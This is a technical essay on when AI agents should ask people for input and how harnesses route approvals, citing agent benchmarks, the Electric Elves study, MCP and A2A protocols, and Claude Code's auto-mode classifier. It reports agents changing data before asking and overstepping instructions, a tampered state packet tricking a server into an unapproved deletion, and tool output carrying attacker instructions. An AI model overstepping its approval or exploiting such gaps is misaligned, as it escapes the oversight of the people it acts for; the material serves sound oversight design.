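*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file was moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered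 it by 0 to 65 points. These numbers are rough, because more than half of the pairs for these two features also differed in some other way.

Every model asked less often when it had to do the work itself than when it judged a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by turning 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but measuring a threshold by questioning a model, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, may make an agent look more cautious than it is. When a written policy listed which actions needed approval, the three models Pochampally tested got 97% to 100% of the decisions right. A company that knows its thresholds should probably write them down for the agent and enforce the important ones in the harness.

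Agents also sometimes act before asking. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where it was unclear which record the user meant. In 38.8% of 495 runs, the agent changed data before asking. The models also asked unnecessary questions in 2.6% to 17.3% of cases, depending on the model, so a general instruction to ask more would probably increase both useful and useless questions.

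*AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often agents asked varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so a threshold measured in one product may not hold for the same model in another.

### When in a task an answer helps

The threshold rule does not account for when an answer arrives. If an agent learns only at the end of a task that it was buying the wrong thing, it has to start again.

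*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. Agents received 84 task descriptions with something missing, then got the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. They couldn't ask for it. In other runs, the agents had the full description from the start or never got the missing information. Four models completed more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

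| Task and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

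In the short tool tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly. In code repair, even very late information was better than none.

The results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the general claim in its summary that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no information at all. The clearest support in the table comes from the short tasks, when a missing input arrived 90% of the way through, but the code repair results contradict the claim. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. A third set of tasks, which imitated office work, was so hard that timing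 made little difference.

In a separate test on the office tasks, the two models that asked questions on their own initiative asked their first one, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through. Judging by the short tool tasks, that is probably too late to ask about the goal.

The information in the main experiment was always correct and arrived immediately. A purchasing agent also has to allow for the manager's response time. If the manager takes an hour to answer a question about what to buy, the agent should probably stop and wait, because most of the work it did without the answer could be wasted. It can make a non-blocking call to ask which price list to use, and work on something else in the meantime.

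In real software projects, much of the missing information also comes out early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real commissions for new software, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. In the original conversations, clients who added requirements after their first message revealed on average 69% of those additions in the first quarter of the conversation. The test likewise required the agent to finish questioning a simulated client before it wrote any code.

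Trinh and colleagues made their agent ask all its questions at the start, and it missed most gaps, but it couldn't look at the database first. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the supplied files and then ask the client about the rest. It makes sense for an agent to look through the material briefly and ask about whatever is unclear before starting work. Early questions still weren't enough for many of the 100 projects. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 67.

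Even a well-timed question has no benefit to weigh against the burden of asking in the threshold rule if the instructions already contain the answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, classified 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement that the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. On the same tasks, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse.

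### Handing over, buying time and taking the decision back

An agent may rightly decide to ask and then get no reply. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they gave each member of their group a software agent called Friday as part of a system called Electric Elves. The system rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. The hardest judgment it regularly had to make was whether a user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but might not answer when asked.

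*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version of Friday that learned from examples when to hand a decision to the user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. This improved results on average but caused some serious mistakes. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

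Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a plan for what to do if the person doesn't respond. They write such a plan as a sequence of letters. H means the agent hands the decision to the human, A means it decides for itself, and D means it changes the arrangements to buy time, for example by postponing the meeting. In H(5)A, the plan that failed, the agent waits five minutes for the human and then acts. In HDHA, it asks, buys time, waits again and then acts.

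To compare plans, they calculate the expected utility of each one:

EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in charge at that time, and W(t) is the loss from having waited until then. Gaining more time causes a loss of its own, but W is then calculated as if less time had passed.

In an invented example, the manager's decision about a purchase is worth 100 and the agent's is worth 60. At the end of each hour, there is a 50% chance that the manager replies. The total cost of waiting is 10 after one hour, 40 after two and 160 after three or more. At a cost of 5, the agent can get the supplier to extend the deadline by an hour, so the next hour of waiting costs only 10.

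| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 60 |
| Wait one hour, then act | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 |
| Wait two hours, then act | 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 |
| Wait until the manager replies | 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 − 0.25 × 60 = 45 |
| Wait one hour, buy an hour, wait again, then act | 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 35 = 72.5 |

Waiting without limit is the worst plan here, although the manager's decisions are much better than the agent's.

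Scerri and colleagues prove that no plan is best in every situation. The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer is greater than the benefit of the person's better judgement. If the loss grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, the agent faces the same choice after an hour as at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Buying time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time adds little if the person is almost certain to answer soon or is unlikely to answer at all.

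In Electric Elves, users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the values in the model were 14.8 for acting alone, −277 for waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking the user and then taking the decision back. The new version of Friday planned from a table of 2,800 situations per meeting and revised its plan as the user moved around. It could postpone a meeting at most three times.

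Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and Friday made at least half of those delays by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier disasters. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some people adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

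When the researchers varied the settings, Friday asked in fewer situations as the expected response time grew, and if replies were slow enough it never asked. The threshold rule has the same effect. Users could prevent this by forbidding certain actions outright. Some banned moving meetings to lunchtime, and others banned Friday from deciding alone in situations where they knew they would respond. The program then looked for the best plan within these limits, however slow the user was. A company could set similar limits on purchases, so that when a manager is late to reply, an agent may ask the supplier for more time but may not place a large order alone.

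### Several agents and one person

If a manager takes 3 minutes to answer one agent's question while four other agents are queued behind it, the question delays those four by a combined 12 minutes. An agent that counts only its own delay will therefore ask too often.

Wang and colleagues include this effect in their model. Each purchase lacks one requirement, which may or may not be in the company's records. In each short period, an agent can search the records, do other work on its task or wait. It can send the manager a question at any point. The manager is available with a fixed probability in each period and answers at most one question. If a search succeeds while the question is open, the agent withdraws the question.

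The model describes each task at any moment by how much independent work remains, how many searches have failed, and whether the requirement is unresolved, waiting for the manager or resolved. It assigns a penalty to each period of delay, each search, each interruption of the manager and each answer. A central program makes all the decisions, with the goal of minimising the expected total penalty.

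Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the delivery limit is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. An agent with nothing else to do should search until this chance gets too low and then ask. When it should switch depends mainly on the penalty for interrupting the manager. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

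Other work can be a reason to ask sooner. One might expect a busy agent to put off its question, because it has something useful to do in the meantime. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the limit is in the records, and one search is certain to find it if so. A search costs 0.1. A period of delay, an interruption and an answer cost 1 each, and the manager is available half the time. The expected costs are:

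| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with other work can do it while the manager answers, whereas searching would take time away from that work. If the manager is unavailable in that period, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The saving is small in this example, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A company that judges its agents by how few questions they ask would therefore sometimes reward the worse policy.

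Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking that scores each task on its own always puts the best question first. Suppose purchase A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being settled by a search, while purchase B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. With just these two, the manager should answer A first. Adding purchase C, which is the least urgent but can't be settled without the manager, reverses that order even though A and B are unchanged. The manager should then answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C.

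Computing the exact best plan takes too long for more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which first solves the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. Comparing these solutions gives the extra penalty when two tasks share a manager instead of each having its own. Suppose two agents have nothing left to do but wait, their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy sums these extra penalties over all pairs to estimate future penalties and, in each period, picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future penalties.

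In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average only 0.07% above the best possible. Its average savings over three simple rules were:

- 18.2% compared with always asking, most urgent task first
- 30.6% compared with always asking in random order
- 28.7% compared with working until blocked, searching once and then asking

Most of this gain came from planning well for each task. Also taking into account the other agents' need for the manager saved only a further 1.1% on average. In a separate set of simulations, the saving from this coordination rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A company with a handful of agents could get most of the benefit by having each agent weigh the cost of searching against the cost of asking.

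Wang and colleagues also had a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks under these policies. It chose the right supplier all 640 times, so the policies differed only in how they used the manager's time. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, coordination saved an average of 11.2% over the version without it. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The manager was a script that always gave the right answer.

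The mathematical model has the same limitation. It assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, which is hard to accept given the evidence on human reviewers. It also assumes that the manager's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, although real managers tend to answer several questions in one sitting. Its agents never act on a guess, so the model can't be used to determine when they should act alone. The basic threshold rule also leaves out searching and other work.

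The policy requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the manager is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but it did worst when the estimate of the manager's availability was too low. In one set of tasks, that error raised the cost to 10.3% above the optimum, and on average the version without coordination did better.

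## Designs for passing a question from an agent to a person

When a purchasing agent asks for approval, or a gate stops it, its question has to be held somewhere until the manager replies. A developer has to decide where to hold it, who can answer it and what the harness does if nobody answers. The seven designs below differ on these points, and many companies will need more than one.

### A prompt that holds the running process

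In Python, the function `input()` shows a question, stops the program and returns whatever the person types, so a developer can let an agent ask a person a question with one line of code. ZenML's guide *Human in the loop*, written for users of the company's agent software Kitaru, lists three problems with this method and recommends another. First, the program saves nothing while it waits, so if the person takes four hours to answer, it has to stay open for four hours, and a restart in that time loses the whole run. Second, the answer can come only from the keyboard where the program is running. Third, if no answer comes, the program waits until somebody closes it.

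A hosting service can end an agent's session while the agent waits for a person. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a service that regularly checks whether each agent is still running. If an agent's main program is blocked waiting for a reviewer, it can't respond to these checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. The service treats the wait like a crash, so the session would end before a manager who needs 20 minutes to read a contract could answer.

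The design avoids some faults of the more elaborate ones. It saves no question that could reach two people or run twice, and the agent acts within seconds of the answer, so an approval has little time to become outdated. It suits a developer who is watching one agent and will reply in a minute or two.

### A suspended task that the answer restarts

The harness can instead write the task down and shut the agent off:

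1. It saves the conversation, the proposed action and the point where the work should resume.
2. It sends the question to the person and closes the agent's process.
3. The person answers hours or days later, perhaps from a phone.
4. A new process, possibly on another machine, loads the saved task and continues with the answer.

In Kitaru, an agent can ask a person a question by calling a tool named `ask_question`. The call returns the person's answer as text, as if the tool had been slow. Anyone with access to the dashboard can answer, unless the developer restricts who can.

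A suspended task survives restarts and uses almost no computing resources while it waits. But it's easy to forget because no stopped program is visible on anyone's screen, so the developer has to add a time limit. The longer gap between question and action also makes stale approvals and repeated actions more likely.

Kitaru prevents a restarted task from applying a stored answer to a different question. It labels each answer with the question's position in the run and a short code computed from the question's wording. A "yes" to a three-week delivery can't be reused as approval of the order, because the labels don't match. But the label doesn't include the date. If someone reruns the task a week later and the agent again asks "Shall I place the order?" at the same point, Kitaru supplies last week's "yes" without asking anyone. A question that includes the price would get a new label when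 the price changes.

The Model Context Protocol has moved to suspension too. In its terms, a server is a program, such as an ordering system, that offers tools, and a client is the agent's side of the connection. In the July 2026 version, a server that needs an answer ends the call with the result "input_required", which carries the question and, if needed, a packet of saved state (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The client asks the person, then repeats the call with the answer and any packet included. The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls.

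Since the packet travels through the client, a dishonest client could change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a packet recording that a person must still confirm the deletion of three files. The client advances the record to the next step and substitutes another file's name, and the server deletes that file as if a person had approved it. The protocol therefore requires servers to protect the packet against changes whenever it affects permissions or business decisions. It also recommends that servers include the user's identity, an expiry time and a code computed from the original request in the packet.

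A client can still send a genuine packet twice. If a packet must work only once, the protocol leaves the server to enforce that by keeping its own record.

The expiry time is hard to choose. In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent asks before it changes a live database, and the packet expires after five minutes. That limits what a thief could do with it, but a manager who comes back after six minutes would approve the change and see it fail. For a purchase, it makes more sense to let the approval last as long as the price is valid.

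### Asking while the work continues

An agent that makes a non-blocking call receives an identifier for its question and continues with other work. The harness has to store the question and record which later steps depend on the answer. If the person doesn't reply, the agent can keep working until only those steps remain. If the agent finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question.

Waymo's cars routinely send questions to remote assistants, and keep driving and deciding while they wait, usually for a few seconds. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explained that a car contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". He wrote that cars resolve "a vast majority" of their requests before an assistant answers.

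He gave no figures. If the claim is true, most of the requests were unnecessary in hindsight, and counting them would greatly overstate how often the cars depend on people. Unnecessary requests are acceptable when assistants have time to spare, but during the San Francisco power cut, precautionary requests helped to create the backlog.

A purchasing manager also takes longer to answer than a Waymo assistant. If a question is withdrawn after the manager has spent two minutes reading about delivery limits, most of the work of answering it has been done for nothing. An agent can reduce this waste by searching the most likely places for the answer before it asks, and the harness can mark a withdrawn question as "no longer needed" so that the manager doesn't wonder where it went.

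The harness also has to handle answers to questions the agent has already withdrawn. In *Tasks*, a Model Context Protocol extension for long jobs, the server returns a task number at once, and the client checks on the task from time to time. Each question within a task has its own key, which the server must never reuse. The server should ignore an answer to a question that has already been answered or replaced by a newer one.

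Before July 2026, a client could start an MCP task without waiting for it, but had to open a blocking connection as soon as the task raised a question (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). Now the client receives the question through an ordinary status check and sends the answer separately.

Cancelling a whole task is less dependable than withdrawing a question. The server has to acknowledge the cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may finish anyway. A manager who cancels a purchase at 16:50 and sees an acknowledgement could still end up buying the parts.

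### A reminder, a second person and a safe default

A timed sequence decides in advance what each stretch of silence leads to. For the 40,000-dollar order, it might look like this:

- **16:30:** the harness asks the manager.
- **16:40:** it sends a reminder to the manager's phone.
- **16:45:** it also asks the finance director, who has authority over the same budget.
- **17:00:** it closes the question without ordering and tells the agent that the price has expired.

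The harness stores the list of people, the times and the final step, so the question can no longer wait forever. AWS recommends such a sequence for every approval and says the final step should typically block the action.

Cars use a shorter version. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to their lane automatically while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that it must intensify after 4 seconds at the latest. If the driver still hasn't taken over 10 seconds after the first warning, or sooner after a severe failure, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. This default has to be good enough on its own because there is no second person to ask. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

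Driverless trucks have a remote specialist instead of a driver, but they also need a default action for when nobody answers a request. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the truck then carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora has made this a safety requirement, so the truck's safety shouldn't depend on a reply.

WS-HumanTask 1.1, a 2010 standard from the industry body OASIS, describes how business software should hand work to people, including what to do when nobody starts a task in time. In its example, a claim needs approval and nobody has started on it within three days. If the amount is below 10,000, the system reminds everyone who could approve the claim, and also notifies the regional manager if the claim has high priority. If the amount is 10,000 or more, the system reassigns the claim to one named person.

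The standard separates a start deadline from a completion deadline. If the manager opens the order at 16:35 and is still reading the contract at 16:45, the start deadline no longer applies, and the harness doesn't need to send a reminder. If nobody has opened it, a reminder is useful. The harness can therefore distinguish a question nobody has opened from one that someone has opened but not answered. A person who opens a question and then forgets it also meets the start deadline, which is why the standard has a completion deadline too.

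A person can also claim a task and become its owner. This prevents two people from giving different answers, which is the main problem with adding a second approver. The company can exclude someone from a task, such as the employee who wants the parts. If the system finds nobody who could do the task, an administrator has to name someone, so a question to a head of production who has left would at least reach a person.

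Deadlines in WS-HumanTask can notify people or reassign the task, but neither provides an answer to the question. The example has no further step if Alan doesn't respond either. A designer would have to add one and decide what the software does if nobody answers.

Oracle's *Escalation, Expiration, and Delegation* describes a similar arrangement in a commercial product, where an unanswered task can expire and go to the assigned person's manager. A more senior person isn't always better able to answer. The finance director has the authority to approve the order but may know nothing about the factory, and a reviewer with 15 minutes and no background is likely to decide on price alone. A question of fact should go next to someone else who knows the fact.

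### Approving a plan or a batch

The manager can approve ten actions at once instead of one at a time, either as a plan before the work starts or as a list when the agent has prepared everything. This means fewer interruptions, and it can also help the manager notice problems that are hard to see in separate requests. For example, a manager who would approve two 6,000-dollar orders to the same supplier on different days may question them when they are listed together.

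The harness has to store the approved actions precisely enough to check later ones against them. If the manager approves "Buy 500 motors of type M-20 for at most 40,000 dollars", ordinary code can check an order against it. Almost any order would fit "Source the motors at the best available price", so if the manager approves that instead, only the model's own judgement keeps the agent to the plan.

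When a batch needs explicit approval, every item waits until the manager answers, including those that nobody would have objected to. One doubtful order can delay nine good ones unless the manager can approve the nine and leave the tenth open. The Tasks extension allows this, since a server can send several questions together, accept answers to some of them and keep waiting for the rest. Batching also creates the risk that the manager will approve everything with one careless click.

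A reviewer can approve a pattern of actions once, and later actions that match it run without a prompt. AWS calls these approvals persistent trust grants and accepts them for routine work. It recommends limiting each grant to a particular command, type of input or resource, letting reviewers revoke it, and excluding the riskiest actions. It advises against grants with no limits on the inputs, because they remove human review from a whole class of actions.

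For a purchasing agent, a sensible grant might cover printer paper from one supplier, up to 60 dollars an order. The grant also needs a limit on total spending, because without one the agent could place a hundred such orders in a month and each would be within its terms.

### An automatic reviewer first

When agents propose thousands of actions a day, software can review them first and leave a person only what it can't settle. Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the process goes like this:

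1. The harness lets harmless actions through without any review, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those.
2. Everything else goes to the classifier. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If that verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and decides whether the block should stand.
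4. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in the session, the harness stops the model and turns to the user. If the agent is running as a script with no user interface, the harness ends the process.

The two passes exist because reasoning is slow and most actions are harmless. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But on a set of only 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second pass also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

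If 0.4% of harmless actions are mistakenly blocked, an agent would need to take about 5,000 of them to collect twenty mistaken blocks, so a session that reaches that limit early is worth reviewing. Three blocks in a row are weaker evidence of a problem, because an agent may try the same harmless task three ways, and a classifier that wrongly blocks the first attempt will probably block the others too.

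The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a command, and it removes the results of the agent's tools because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A similar reviewer for purchases would receive the order without the quote it was based on.

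AWS argues instead that ordinary code should decide which actions are risky, based on the type of action, the resource and context such as the time of day. A language model exposed to the same untrusted text as the agent could also be misled by it, so a model's opinion can only be an extra input. Code is harder to fool but takes less account of what the user wanted. A company could reasonably use both, with fixed rules for orders above 10,000 dollars and a model for everything that no rule covers.

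A person's failure to reply matters less in this design because most actions never reach a person. But the person never sees the classifier's mistakes, which is a new fault. The user who gets the twentieth block also has little context for it after an hour of not being asked anything.

### A limit on open questions

The other designs let twenty agents ask one manager twenty questions at once. A harness can prevent this by limiting the number of open questions per manager. If each answer takes 3 minutes and the company wants no question to wait more than 15 minutes for a manager who is at work, the limit can be five. When a sixth agent needs to ask, the harness makes it wait until one of the five questions is answered.

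The manager sees a list they can finish, and the sixth agent can refresh its facts before it asks, though it doesn't get its answer any sooner. The harness can also avoid starting new purchases while the list is full, which provides most of the benefit.

Zoox, which runs robotaxis, limits demand in this way. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are stretched, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Taking a car off the road before it picks up a passenger is much easier than dealing with it in the middle of an intersection.

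When a question exceeds the limit on questions, the harness should hold it rather than reject it, because an agent that receives an error may treat the person as unavailable and guess. The limit also needs an exception for urgent requests. Otherwise, five questions about packaging could block one about an order whose price expires at 17:00. One simple solution is to reserve a place for requests with a deadline.

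If the manager leaves on Friday with five questions open, every agent that needs an answer stops for the weekend.

A related limit applies to repeated requests for input from a single tool. Körbächer notes that nothing in the Model Context Protocol stops a server from replying "input_required" forever. He recommends that servers count the rounds and give up after a sensible number, and Caldeira recommends the same for clients.

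### What current protocols provide

These designs are easier to build if programs from different companies agree on how to describe a question. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers:

- **Accept:** the person submitted the form.
- **Decline:** the person explicitly refused. The server might offer an alternative.
- **Cancel:** the person closed the window without choosing, or the page failed to load. The server might ask again later.

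This design distinguishes a refusal from a dismissed window, but "cancel" still covers both a person who walked away and a broken browser. A person who does nothing sends no answer, and servers must not assume they will receive one.

The forms are deliberately simple, with text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices. A server can supply default values, which clients that support them should fill in beforehand. This saves typing for a delivery address, but if a badly designed server sets "I approve this order" to "yes" by default, a manager in a hurry can approve a 40,000-dollar order by pressing "Submit".

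A server that needs a password or payment details has to send the person to a web page instead of using a form, so that the secret never passes through the agent's side. "Accept" then means only that the person agreed to open the page, and the server finds out separately whether they did anything there.

The protocol requires servers to tie each question to a particular user. It provides no way to name a second approver, pass the question to a colleague or set a deadline after which it goes to someone else. A company that wants timed escalation has to build it outside the protocol.

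Agent2Agent is a protocol for giving work to an agent that another company may have built. The caller can see the state of the task but not the agent's tools, model or plan. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states. In two of them the task is paused, either because the agent needs input or because it needs the caller to prove its identity or grant access. By default, the caller's request blocks until the task finishes or pauses, though a developer can change this with one setting. Ghumare suspects this default whenever someone complains that a long job timed out.

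The caller can tell from the pause that something is missing, but not who should supply it. *Advanced*, a manual page for the agent framework AG2, describes one approach: when a remote agent asks for input, the local agent runs a function that puts the question to its own user, then continues with the reply. The function could also let a model answer, so a supplier's agent that asks "Does your company accept these terms?" could receive the same "yes" from a person or a model.

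Deadlines are up to the developer here as well. The blog post *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* calls an approval that has waited three days without escalation "a stuck workflow". It recommends deciding during design, rather than during an incident, who may cancel a task.

WS-HumanTask has most of what the newer protocols leave out: possible and excluded approvers, deadlines, reassignment, and a history that records who held the task before and after each event. People can delegate a task to one colleague or forward it to several. But it was designed for claims and forms that a business process produces at known points, not for questions that a model may produce at any moment. Like the newer protocols, it also doesn't check whether a price has changed since somebody gave approval.

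### The 40,000-dollar order as a suspended task

The following pseudocode (a program in simplified form) takes the order through a suspended task. At 16:30, the agent tries to buy 500 motors at 80 dollars each. A rule in the harness holds the order back and saves this request:

```
request = {
  id:         a new random number,     # good for one answer
  purchase:   "P-2207",                # same for every agent on this job
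  action:     "place_order",
  arguments:  { supplier: "Smith", part: "M-20",
                quantity: 500, total: 40000 },
  approvers:  ["manager", "finance director"],
  expires:    17:00 today,
  status:     "open"
}
save(request, conversation)
notify("manager")
stop the agent's process
```

When someone replies, or when time runs out, the harness does this:

```
on answer(id, person, decision):       # "approved" or "refused"
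  r = load(id)
  if now >= r.expires:            reject the answer
  if person not in r.approvers:   reject the answer
  if not change_status(id, from "open", to decision):
                                  reject the answer   # already closed
  record(id, person, decision, now)
  resume(id)

at r.expires:
  if change_status(id, from "open", to "expired"):
                                  resume(id)
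```

Then a new process takes up the task:

```
resume(id):
  r = load(id)
  if r.status is not "approved":       tell the agent why, and end
  if now >= r.expires:                 tell the agent it expired, and end
  if current_price(r) > r.arguments.total:      ask again, and end
  if the approver may no longer spend the total: ask again, and end
  if not reserve(r.purchase):          end     # bought or being bought
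  supplier.order(r.arguments, reference = r.purchase)
  mark_as_ordered(r.purchase)
```

The request contains the order itself, not the agent's description of it, and the harness builds the manager's screen from the order's fields. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) uses a refund to show why this matters. An agent could write that it is refunding a customer for a damaged item, which sounds fine. If ordinary code built the screen from the order records, it would show "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", and most people would notice the error.

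The function `change_status` succeeds only if the request is still open, and the database must check and change the status in a single step. If the manager and the finance director answer at the same moment, the first answer counts and the second person is told that the question is closed. The same check prevents a double click from being recorded as two answers.

If the manager approves at 16:50 but the harness restarts the task only at 17:10, the second check for expiry stops the order. If the supplier had raised the price early, at 16:55, the price check would have detected the change. The price could still change between the check and the order, so the order also includes the agreed total, and the supplier's system must reject it if the price no longer matches.

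The harness checks the approver's authority again when the task resumes, because that authority can change during the wait. For example, a manager may move to another department while a task waits for several days. Holloran adds that approvers should be able to carry out the action themselves. Otherwise, an employee who can't issue a 5,000-dollar refund could have one issued by approving an agent's request for it.

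Two identifiers are necessary because they prevent different mistakes. The random number ensures that each request gets one answer. It can't prevent a second order if a parent agent gives up and starts another subagent on the same job, because the second subagent's request would have a different number. The purchase number prevents this, since both requests share P-2207 and only one of them can reserve it. Holloran suggests using the tool call's identifier to prevent repeats, which handles a retry of the same call but not two agents with the same job.

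The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes a record of this kind more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), when a connection breaks before the server's reply arrives, the client must resend its request with a new number. An ordering system that recognised repeats only by that number would treat the resent request as a new order.

If the harness crashes after sending the order but before marking the purchase as ordered, P-2207 stays reserved. No other agent can then buy the motors, which is safe but may leave the factory without any. The harness has to search the supplier's records for an order with the reference P-2207. If it finds one, it marks the purchase as ordered. Otherwise, it should ask a person, or resend the order if the supplier refuses duplicates with the same reference.

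The code doesn't send a reminder or bring in the finance director at 16:45. Each would need another timer like the one at 17:00. The code also can't make the manager read the screen, and every check still passes if the motors are the wrong type.

### Matching the design to the question

What the harness does by default when nobody answers should depend on how easily someone can undo the action. The more urgent the question, the less time the harness can wait before it asks someone else. If there are too many requests, one person can't answer them individually.

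| Situation | Can it be undone? | Urgency | Requests | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tests one agent at a desk | Mostly | Minutes | Few | A prompt that holds the process |
| The agent needs to know which price list to use and has other work | Yes | Hours | Moderate | Ask while working, and withdraw the question if the agent finds the answer |
| A contract needs a signature next week | No | Days | Few | A suspended task with reminders |
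| The 40,000-dollar order expires at 17:00 | No | Under an hour | Few | A suspended task, then a second approver, then no order |
| A vehicle needs help on a busy road | No | Seconds | Few on most days | A request while driving, with a safe stop if nobody answers |
| Fifty similar orders come up every month | Partly | Low | Many, predictable | A batch, or a standing approval with a limit on the total |
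| A coding agent runs hundreds of commands | Mostly, with some exceptions | Seconds | Very many | An automatic reviewer, with fixed rules that send the exceptions to a person |
| A port closes and twenty agents ask about delivery | Varies | Hours | A sudden surge | A limit on open questions, and one answer for all agents in the same position |
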